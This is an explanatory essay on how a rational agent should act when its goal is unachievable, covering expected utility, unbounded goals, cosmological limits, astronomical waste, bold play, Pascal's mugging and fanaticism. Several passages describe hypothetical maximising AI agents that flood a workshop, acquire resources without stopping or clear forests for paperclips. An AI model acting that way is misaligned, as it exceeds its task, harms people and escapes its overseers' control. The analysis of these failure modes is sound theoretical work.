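# How an agent should act when its goal cannot be achieved

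## What it means for a goal to be unachievable

An unachievable goal is one that nothing an agent can do will bring about. An agent is any person, organisation or machine that acts to achieve something. Unachievable goals are common. For example, a traveller wants a direct flight between two cities that no airline connects, or a mathematician tries to prove a false statement. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and values, covers how a rational agent should behave in such cases.

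Aristotle, in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, distinguished wishing from choosing. A person can sensibly wish for immortality but would seem silly claiming to have chosen it, because we choose only what we think our own efforts could bring about. Modern decision theory makes a similar distinction. An agent's values can rank every outcome, but the agent can choose only among the options it has. Most of the trouble with unachievable goals comes from valuing outcomes that none of those options can bring about.

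### Utility and gambles

Decision theorists start from preferences. An agent prefers some outcomes to others, and it also prefers some gambles to others, a gamble being an option that may lead to different outcomes with different probabilities. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

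EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

On the standard view a rational agent is a maximiser: it picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore determine how much risk the agent should accept for the sake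 of a better outcome.

Utilities can be rescaled, much as temperatures are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing the preferences they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If we give them 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences. In general, multiplying every utility by a positive number *a* and adding a constant *b* changes each option's expected utility from EU to *a* × EU + *b*, because the probabilities sum to one, so the order of the options stays the same.

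The utility an agent assigns to failure, whether 0 or minus a million, matters only if some other outcome has a different utility. If all outcomes have the same utility, the agent has no reason to prefer any option, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes such a system as having, in effect, no final goals. An agent whose goal is out of reach can end up in the same position, even if its utility function gives different outcomes different utilities, when all the outcomes it can still reach have the same one.

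### Four kinds of unachievable goal

The simplest case is a fixed target that no option reaches. *SUN* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (the training of software by trial and reward), defines a goal as unreachable if the probability of ever arriving at it is zero under every policy, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. A goal can therefore be reachable even if its chance of success is very small or the average time to reach it is infinite. Whether a goal is unreachable also depends on which policies are included. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), distinguished the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that the agent considers, and noted that failure within the smaller set may lead it to look for more. Agents usually have evidence only that they have found no way to reach a goal, which is a weaker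 claim than that no way exists.

A second kind of unachievable goal is to maximize a quantity that has no maximum. Suppose someone may name any whole number and will receive that many pounds. They can get any sum they name, but they could always have named a larger one, so they cannot carry out the instruction "do the best you can". Physical limits may rule out unlimited quantities in practice. But the payoffs need not be large. If an agent may pick any number up to 1 and receives what it picks, except that it receives nothing for picking 1, there is still no best choice, because it can always get closer to 1 but never reach it.

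Requirements can also contradict each other. In Simon's paper, a payoff has several components, each with its own minimum, and an option is satisfactory only if it meets every minimum. Such an option may not exist, even when each minimum is easy to meet alone. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) traces a family of impossibility theorems in ethics to a conflict of this type among three aims: maximising total wellbeing, maximising average wellbeing, and avoiding suffering. According to that paper, similar conflicts are likely among almost any competing aims, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. More time or money, which can sometimes bring a distant target within reach, cannot resolve a logical contradiction.

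Finally, a goal may refer to something that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* points out that a person can want a fountain of eternal youth and search for one, but cannot stumble across one. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of AI agents that operate computers, includes a request for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, although YouTube dates from 2005. In these cases it is at least clear what would count as success. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a deeper version of the problem, in which a machine's designers have defined its goal by the movement of atoms. If the machine then replaces its classical physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, it can no longer work out which states of the world count as better under its goal.

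These kinds sometimes overlap. *TREK* (2026), a test of travel planning for AI agents, contains 800 tasks, of which 267 are provably infeasible. In 89 of these, the request names a hotel, attraction or type of car that does not exist in any of the cities. Another 89 require a direct leg that no flight serves, and the remaining 89 set a budget below the lowest possible cost of the trip. A nonexistent hotel is clearly a missing object, but an insufficient budget could be called either a target out of reach or a contradiction between the trip and the price. The cause still matters because it determines whether another hotel, another route or more money would help. *TREK* therefore scores a refusal higher if it names the right cause.

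### All-or-nothing and graded goals

How much an agent loses when a goal turns out to be impossible depends on whether partial success has value. It has none when the goal is all-or-nothing, so every failure has the same value. When the goal is graded, an agent that can't fully achieve it still does better by achieving more of it.

Simon's simplest payoff function has two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. In his example, a house seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unacceptable. One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and that the two-valued function may in any case approximate a finer one well enough.

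Formal work on artificial agents often treats goals as all-or-nothing. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as one that maximises the probability of achieving its goal, and a competent agent as one whose success rate is within a set proportion of the optimal rate. These definitions are sensible for achievable goals, but if the best possible success rate is zero, every policy is optimal, including doing nothing.

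The line between the two types is less firm than it looks, and it was Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, who showed why. An agent with a known target should maximise the probability of meeting it. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure what the target is, and that the uncertainty is independent of the results of its actions. Then maximising the probability of meeting the target is the same as maximising expected utility, with the utility of a result *x* equal to the probability that *x* is enough:

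U(x) = P(x meets the target)

If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2,000, a result of 500 has utility 1/4 and a result of 1,000 has utility 1/2. So an agent that cares only about success, but does not know exactly what success requires, behaves as if its goal were graded.

### Three things that may be unbounded

Writers on this subject use "unbounded" for three different things, and arguments about one do not automatically carry over to the others.

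A utility function is unbounded if outcomes can be better without limit. This differs from infinite utility, because every outcome may have a finite utility even though no utility is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility treats the two separately because unbounded utility has its own paradoxes, such as the St Petersburg gamble, a single bet with infinite expected utility.

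Utility may be bounded even when the quantity an agent pursues is not. Let the utility of *n* paperclips be n/(n + 1,000). A thousand clips are then worth 0.5 and nine thousand 0.9, but no number of clips is worth 1. An agent that can make any number of clips still has no best option, even though its utility has an upper limit. Conversely, an agent may value every clip equally, without limit, in a world with a limited amount of metal.

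The time or resources an agent may spend can be open-ended even when everything else has a limit. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates this with a version of the sorcerer's apprentice story. A broomstick is ordered to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full, and cannot go higher. But the broomstick is a maximiser, and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

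### One paperclip maker, three goals

Making as many paperclips as possible is Arbital's example of an open-ended goal, and paperclips also serve to show how much depends on the way a designer writes a goal down. Imagine a machine in a world with enough matter for 1,000 clips. It has three plans. A slow run turns 79% of the matter into clips for certain. A fast run has an even chance of using all the matter or only 60% of it. The machine can also stand idle. Consider three versions of its goal:

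- (a) Each clip has the same value, so utility is the number of clips.
- (b) Only reaching 2,000 clips counts, so utility is 1 for 2,000 or more and 0 otherwise.
- (c) Closeness to 2,000 counts, so utility is minus the distance from 2,000.

We can isolate the effect of impossibility by comparing this world with one that has twice the matter, which is just enough to make 2,000 clips. The last three columns give expected utility.

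| Matter for | Plan | Clips made | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Slow run | 1,580 | 1,580 | 0 | −420 |
| 2,000 | Fast run | 2,000 or 1,200 | 1,600 | 0.5 | −400 |
| 2,000 | Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |
| 1,000 | Slow run | 790 | 790 | 0 | −1,210 |
| 1,000 | Fast run | 1,000 or 600 | 800 | 0 | −1,200 |
| 1,000 | Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |

In both worlds, under (a) and (c), the fast run narrowly beats the slow run, and both beat standing idle. The two goals lead to the same choices because, up to 2,000 clips, (c) equals (a) minus 2,000, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which option is best. They would differ only in a world where the agent could make more than 2,000 clips.

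The measure of closeness affects which run is better. If the penalty is the square of the distance, large shortfalls count for more, and the slow run scores higher in the smaller world (−1,464,100 against −1,480,000). But the slow run also scores higher in the larger world, so the reversal comes from the gaps between utilities, as it did with the umbrella, and not from the target being out of reach.

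Goal (b), by contrast, clearly favours the fast run in the larger world but gives all three plans a score of 0 in the smaller one. There, the machine has no more reason to make 1,000 clips than to make none. What it does next depends on how it breaks ties, which its utility function doesn't specify.

A very small doubt is also enough to break that tie. Suppose the machine gives a probability of one in a million to the possibility that someone measured the matter wrongly and there is enough for 2,000 clips. This is its residual credence, the probability it still gives to success after seeing the argument that success is impossible. Under (b), the fast run now has an expected utility of one in two million, and the other plans still have 0. Multiplying every utility by two million changes no choice and makes the scores 1, 0 and 0. The machine therefore prefers the fast run as definitely as if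 success were likely, and it would give up any number of clips to keep that chance. Under (a), the same doubt raises the fast run's score from 800 to 800.0008.

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have defended six main answers to the question of what an agent should do when its goal is out of reach:

- The agent should get as close to the goal as it can.
- The agent should gamble on whatever chance of full success remains, however slim.
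- The mistake lies in unbounded utility, and a rational agent's utility function should have an upper limit.
- The agent should fix a level that is good enough and accept any option that reaches it.
- The agent should stop trying.
- The agent should revise the goal into one that it can pursue.

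## The view that the agent should get as close as it can

On the simplest view, an agent that learns it can't achieve its goal should still take the best option it has, as it would have done anyway. A maximiser needs to be able to rank its options, but it doesn't need the top of its scale to be attainable. A charity that wants to end hunger but can't still has reason to feed 900 people rather than 800, just as it would if ending hunger were possible. The paperclip maker behaved this way under goals (a) and (c), choosing the same plan with matter for 1,000 clips as with matter for 2,000.

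Closeness here means closeness in utility, not progress along the original route. A town with only nine tenths of the money for a bridge shouldn't build part of the bridge, and should probably buy a ferry instead. Learning that a goal is impossible can therefore change what an agent does, because some options were worth taking only as steps towards the goal, but the agent still uses the same rule to choose.

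The view is harder to apply to a quantity that has no maximum, because there may be no best option. One defence is that physics limits the quantity even if the utility function doesn't. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of clips, n, and physics rules out more than N. A bounded function that equals n up to N and stays at N above that gives each option the same expected utility as the original does, because no option can lead to more than N clips. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if its utility were bounded. Since clips come in whole numbers, there must also be a highest attainable number.

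### How much is within reach

Whether such an N exists depends on cosmology. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) worked out the limits on distance. Space is expanding, and on the standard model a constant dark energy makes the expansion accelerate. As a result, light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe.

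The reachable region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or roughly three galaxies. After a billion years about 20% will be gone, and after 150 billion years only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, will remain. A civilisation's speed of travel matters far more than an early start, because at a tenth of the speed of light it could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of the total matter, and Ord notes that we have little idea how to use dark matter and may never be able to use the gas.

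Finite energy does not by itself imply a finite future, because an agent might use less and less of it. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that living things could last for ever on a finite store by cooling down, thinking more slowly and hibernating for longer and longer periods. In Dyson's model, subjective time passes in proportion to temperature while power use falls with the square of temperature. Let temperature fall over time as t^(−0.4), and let the fraction of time spent awake fall at the same rate. Then:

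subjective time ∝ ∫ t^(−0.8) dt, which grows without limit

energy used ∝ ∫ t^(−1.2) dt, which approaches a finite total

In 2000 Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that the scheme fails. An accelerating universe has a faint radiation of its own, which never cools below about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Nothing can stay colder than that without using energy, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling and the stored energy runs out. They also gave an argument that applies to any expanding universe. A machine with finite memory must erase old data to do new work, each erasure leaves it in a lower energy state, and a finite machine has only finitely many such states. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that an analogue computer would escape this objection, though the hibernation scheme still does not work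 if the acceleration continues.

Krauss and Starkman later put a number on the limit, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). They imagined an observer who sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Machines more than halfway to the horizon could never get anything back, and the expansion weakens the beams from the rest, so the observer collects at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Erasing one bit of information costs at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. At the lowest background temperature that comes to about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules, which gives:

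3.5 × 10^67 J ÷ 2.6 × 10^−53 J per bit ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits

This is the kind of N the defence needs, at least for an agent that wants its results in one place. Present technology is nowhere near it. Gurses (2026) estimates in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* that today's logic gates use about 60 million times the minimum energy, even at the present much warmer background temperature.

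The formula kT ln 2 also seems to give a maximiser a reason to put off its work, since computation takes less energy as the universe cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested as a possible reason why we see no aliens that advanced civilisations might gather resources early and then lie dormant for more than a trillion years, after which each joule would yield up to 10^30 times as much computation. If the cooling never stopped, waiting a little longer would always be better and a maximiser would never begin. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The temperature floor removes the paradox, because the universe reaches it after about 1.4 trillion years and waiting longer then brings no further gain.

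Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the calculation assumes a civilisation must dump its waste heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasure of bits and push the resulting disorder into the cold body. This uses up the temperature difference, which allows as many erasures now as it would in a trillion years. On this account, waiting gains a civilisation nothing until it controls all the matter within reach and has used up every such difference. The total number of erasures is still finite, but the agent should start work at once.

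All these figures rest on the standard cosmological model, which looks less secure than it did. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit it. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model in which dark energy has recently weakened. Within that model, and given the chosen data and prior assumptions, there is a 93.8% probability of conditions that would eventually reverse the expansion and make the universe collapse. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the acceleration continues, but that does not rule out a later reversal.

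Different physics might remove the limit. Ord notes that if dark energy behaves so that the universe's expansion stops accelerating, there is no longer a finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. Decaying matter and rival civilisations might still leave each civilisation a finite share, but Ord thinks infinite computation might then just be possible. A collapse would not guarantee a limit either. *The Beginning and the End* describes "omega-point" models in which a collapsing universe allows an unlimited number of computational steps. So a finite world makes utility bounded in practice only for an agent that is certain its world is finite. If the agent has any doubt, its choices may depend on very improbable cosmologies.

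### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what follows if the open-ended goal is to create as much good life as possible. Stars are already burning with nobody using their energy, so every delay in settling space has a cost. Bostrom estimated it from three figures:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars.
- Advanced technology could use each star to run 10^42 computer operations per second.
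- Simulating one human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second.

Dividing the second figure by the third gives 10^25 minds per star, and so 10^38 in the supercluster. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means the loss of 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. For those who doubt that a computer could run a mind, Bostrom also gave an estimate that assumes 10^10 biological people per star. The loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

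The argument also assumes that the lives are worth living, that each counts for as much no matter how many others there are, and that a life does not count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thought these assumptions could be relaxed somewhat, provided that a significant part of what matters still adds up in this way.

So far this looks like a case for haste. But a delay loses a small part of the future, and an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential, loses nearly all of it. Let p be the probability that humanity survives to settle space, and suppose the value would accrue evenly over T years. After a delay of d years, the expected value is p × (1 − d/T) of the maximum. Raising p by one percentage point is worth the delay if

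(p + 0.01) × (1 − d/T) > p, which means d < T × 0.01/(p + 0.01)

The table gives the longest delay worth accepting, first for a future of a billion years and then for Ord's rate of loss of one part in five billion a year.

| Chance of survival rises from | Future of 1 billion years | Ord's rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 10 million years | 50 million years |
| 50% to 51% | 20 million years | 98 million years |
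| 10% to 11% | 91 million years | 455 million years |

Bostrom's statement that one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years matches the least favourable of these cases. He concludes that people who want to maximise total value should put safety ahead of speed. This conclusion has since become so familiar that, as the online reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes, writers often use that phrase for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

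The number of lives does not appear in the formula, so someone who thinks 10^29 lives per second is a trillion times too high should still make the same trade between speed and safety. The size of the estimate does matter when comparing these efforts with something else, such as saving people who are alive now. Bostrom argued that speed gets much more weight if our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway, because those people must survive long enough to benefit.

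### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this sort are too high by many orders of magnitude. He quotes a later claim of Bostrom's that if the future holds 10^16 lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8), but Thorstad objects that the risk in question is cumulative across all the centuries in which those lives would be lived. A population of one billion would take a billion years, or ten million centuries, to reach 10^16 lives. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must average no more than about two in a million per century. A tiny change in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in risk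 in every century to come, and few actions taken today could achieve that.

Thorstad adds that the estimates ignore background risk, so preventing one catastrophe appears to secure the future even though another might soon end it. They also assume a population near the maximum that available resources could support, although realistic projections show population falling. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry likewise notes that Bostrom's figures describe how many people could exist rather than how many we should expect, but adds that Bostrom meant them to be extremely conservative.

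In separate work, Thorstad argued that people who think existential risk is high should usually place less value on reducing it. To see why, suppose each century brings extinction with probability r and has value v if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If we remove all the risk from the present century and none from later ones, that value rises to v/r. The gain is v, the value of one century, whatever r is.

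Constant risk also reduces the delay worth accepting for the sake of safety. At 0.1% a year, a figure associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, humanity can expect to last about another thousand years. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Even at a tenth of the risk, though, the acceptable delay is only about a century.

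The more important reply is that risk may not stay constant. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that we should give a non-trivial probability to humanity reaching a state in which extinction is very unlikely, and that this preserves most of the case. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years gives an expected future of at least ten million years, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead making a similar point, that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

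Bentham's Bulldog is right that the longest futures dominate the average. But the reply then depends on whether risk can fall almost to zero and stay there. Thorstad questions this assumption, and nobody has much evidence about it. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to the chance that future value is unbounded. Anyone who has relied on a finite world to keep utility bounded can't consistently accept that part of the reply.

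Even if all of Thorstad's objections succeeded, they would not refute the general view, because they concern how much value is achievable. A maximiser persuaded by them would still maximise, but would put its effort elsewhere.

### Acquisition without a stopping point

A more troubling consequence is that an agent with an open-ended goal always has a reason to acquire more resources. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and Bennett and colleagues find that the cooling of the universe adds to the incentive. A civilisation could use even inert matter to build insulated containers, trap some of the background radiation in them and exploit the difference in temperature. The incentive applies to any project that takes work, including art on the scale of a galaxy. Bennett and colleagues remark that one might hope such a civilisation would keep a few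 stars as a public art project. Whether real agents would seek resources in this way is disputed.

A finite universe does little to restrain such an agent. If its utility is the number of clips, the last clip that physics allows is worth as much as the first, and the agent stops only when it runs out of matter or energy. If its utility is instead n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of clips, then once it has a million clips, all the clips in the universe could add less than 0.001 to its utility, so a small drawback or risk is enough to make it stop. Utility is bounded in practice in both cases, but only the second agent has a reason to leave anything alone. Sandberg and colleagues say that civilisations with bounded utility might be content to stay at home. On their calculation, the mass of the Earth, used late enough, would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe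 now. They add that staying at home is risky if more expansive civilisations are around.

A defender of the view can blame the goal, since an agent that wants only clips will sacrifice forests, but giving forests some utility as well protects them only up to a point. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of clips plus 10^12 if it leaves the forests standing. It will clear them once doing so would yield more than 10^12 clips. Any part of a utility function that can grow without limit eventually outweighs a part that can't, if the agent has enough resources. Bostrom relied on much the same fact in arguing that only some of what matters has to add up across lives.

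### Goals with nothing in between

Under the paperclip maker's goal (b), every plan scored the same once 2,000 clips were out of reach, so the view gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. The same can happen with the goal of living for ever. Krauss and Starkman concluded that eternal life is impossible, but took some comfort from the fact that physics might allow a civilisation to last more than 10^50 years. An agent that values each extra year would have an immense amount to gain from lasting that long, but one that values only eternity would gain no more than if it died tomorrow.

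Judging that 10^50 years is closer requires a measure of closeness, which the agent's utility function doesn't contain. Adding one would make the goal graded. The measure could be years lived, thoughts completed, or the probability of surviving the next century, and the original goal gives no reason to choose one over the others. As with the clips, a very small doubt about whether the goal is impossible would break the tie. Krauss and Starkman themselves allow that a civilisation might conceivably create a new universe and pass information into it.

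## The view that a slim chance justifies extreme gambles

With goal (b), the paperclip maker would give up any number of clips for a one-in-two-million chance of making 2,000, because success has utility 1 and every failure has utility 0. An option's expected utility therefore equals its chance of success, and a maximiser picks the option with the highest chance. Money, health and other people's interests affect its choice only if they change that chance. It would accept any other loss to raise the chance from zero to one in a billion, even though it fully expects to fail.

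People can be in this position too. In an example that Shepp (2009) takes from the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, the mafia will kill a gambler who doesn't repay a debt. The gambler is in a casino with less than the full sum. Repaying half would be no better than repaying nothing, so all that matters is how to bet.

### Bold play

Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are against a gambler, no strategy gives her a better chance of reaching her target than bold play, which means staking everything she has, or just the amount she still needs if that is less. Siegrist sets out the mathematics in *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose she has $25, needs $100, and bets on red at American roulette, which pays even money and has an 18 in 38 chance of winning. With bold play, she needs to double her money twice in a row, and the chance of that is (18/38)² ≈ 22.4%.

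If she makes equal small bets instead, her chance is

P(success) = ((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

where p is the chance of winning a game, q is the chance of losing it, and x and a are her money and her target, both counted in bets. With $1 bets, x is 25 and a is 100, which gives 0.034%, or about one chance in 2,900.

| Bet | Chance of reaching $100 | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| $1 each time | 0.034% | 474 |
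| $5 each time | 9.6% | 59 |
| $25 each time | 21.2% | 2.9 |
| Bold play | 22.4% | 1.5 |

Bold play gives her a better chance because the casino keeps, on average, 2/38 of every dollar she stakes, and bold play stakes fewer dollars in total. She finishes with either $100 or nothing, so her average final sum is $100 times her chance of success. That sum also equals her original $25 minus the casino's average take. Playing boldly, she stakes $48.68 on average and the casino takes $2.56 of it, leaving her an average of $22.44 and so a 22.4% chance. With $1 bets, she stakes about $474 on average and the casino takes nearly all of her $25. In a fair game, the casino takes nothing on average and her chance is 25% with either strategy, while in a game that favours her, small bets are best.

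Siegrist proves that nothing beats bold play by considering a gambler who changes only her first bet. Let V(x) be the chance of success under bold play, starting with x. If she stakes some other amount y first and plays boldly afterwards, her chance is pV(x + y) + qV(x − y). When the odds are against her, this is never more than V(x), and it follows that no strategy does better. Some do equally well, such as playing boldly for half the target first and only then for all of it.

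The theorem assumes that she knows the odds, that they stay the same, that she can stake any amount she has, and that only reaching the target counts. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Bold play is still best in this game if inflation keeps raising the target, a case Chen (2012) discusses. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) presents strategies for a gambler who doesn't know the odds, which are nearly optimal whatever the odds are.

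Bold play is not always best when there is a limit on bets, as Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. Schweinsberg (2004) explains why in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose the limit is $30 and the gambler has $49 and needs $100. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19, and three wins in a row take her only to $38, $68 and $98. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins take her to $40, $70 and $100. When each win is very unlikely, needing one fewer win outweighs any other difference between the two bets, so the slightly smaller bet is better.

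A gambler doesn't have to like risk to use bold play. With $99 she would stake only $1. She takes extreme risks when the target is far away, and she takes more of them the further away it is. If she needed $26 million, she would have to win 20 times in a row, staking everything each time, and her chance would be about one in three million. Bold play would still be her best strategy, although a gambler who valued every dollar equally would not play at all.

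### Prizes without limit

A graded goal gives some protection against such gambles, because whatever the agent stakes also has value. But the protection fails if utility is unbounded. Suppose an agent has seen a proof that a project can't work but still gives it a one-in-a-million chance, perhaps because it may have misread the proof. The project then has higher expected utility than a guaranteed good if success would be more than a million times as valuable. For example, the project would have to save more than a billion lives to outweigh saving 1,000 for certain.

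One in a million is not an absurdly small probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against risks of that size. But the same reasoning applies to a probability of one in 10^100 if the prize is large enough.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the best-known example. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

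The probability of a threat may not fall fast enough to offset its growing size. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, which gives a hypothesis a prior probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Adding another arrow to the number of victims takes only a few bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number grows beyond comparison. We could also penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but Yudkowsky pointed out that this would count against the existence of distant galaxies, since lights painted on the sky would take less computation.

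Commenters on the post objected that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Equal probabilities would cancel out, but with stakes this large, the slightest difference between them would determine whether the agent should pay. Yudkowsky was confident that paying would be a mistake but could not satisfactorily explain why. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would have no instinct to stop.

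Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue in 2009, with smaller numbers and a promise in place of the threat. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger can work magic at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet. The expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic.

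Claims about the far future can have this form. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, notes that on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives. An agent that chose to cut the risk would let the 100,000 people die, and the cut would almost certainly make no difference.

### Fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks that we should accept such gambles. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defends the following principle:

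Fanaticism is the view that, for any good of value v and any probability ε above zero, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε is better than getting v for certain.

Wilkinson's main example concerns a project that may well be impossible. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would be certain to prevent a death from malaria with the money. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, in the hope of running happy minds for ever. This is a version of Dyson's scheme for endless life, which Krauss and Starkman argued can't work. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's paper, calls the project "probably physically impossible". But the donor can't be certain that it's impossible, and success would bring infinitely many happy lives. If fanaticism is true, the donor should fund the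 research, even if the donation has only a one in 10^100 chance of making the difference.

Most people find this view absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% chance doesn't matter, but it is much weaker evidence against our intuitions about chances of one in 10^100, which nobody has practice judging.

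If physics ruled out any outcome worth more than N, a chance smaller than v/N could never outweigh a guaranteed good of value v. But anyone who pursues the positronium project is betting that there is no such limit.

### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how a series of reasonable choices can lead to fanaticism. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. You accept. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

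| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years accepts all of them and almost certainly dies that night. Each trade looks good, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

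- Recklessness, their name for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. The last ticket really is better than the first, and so is any tiny chance of a large enough prize.
- Timidity. At some point it is right to refuse a trade that costs a sliver of probability, however much larger the prize becomes.
- Non-transitivity. Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

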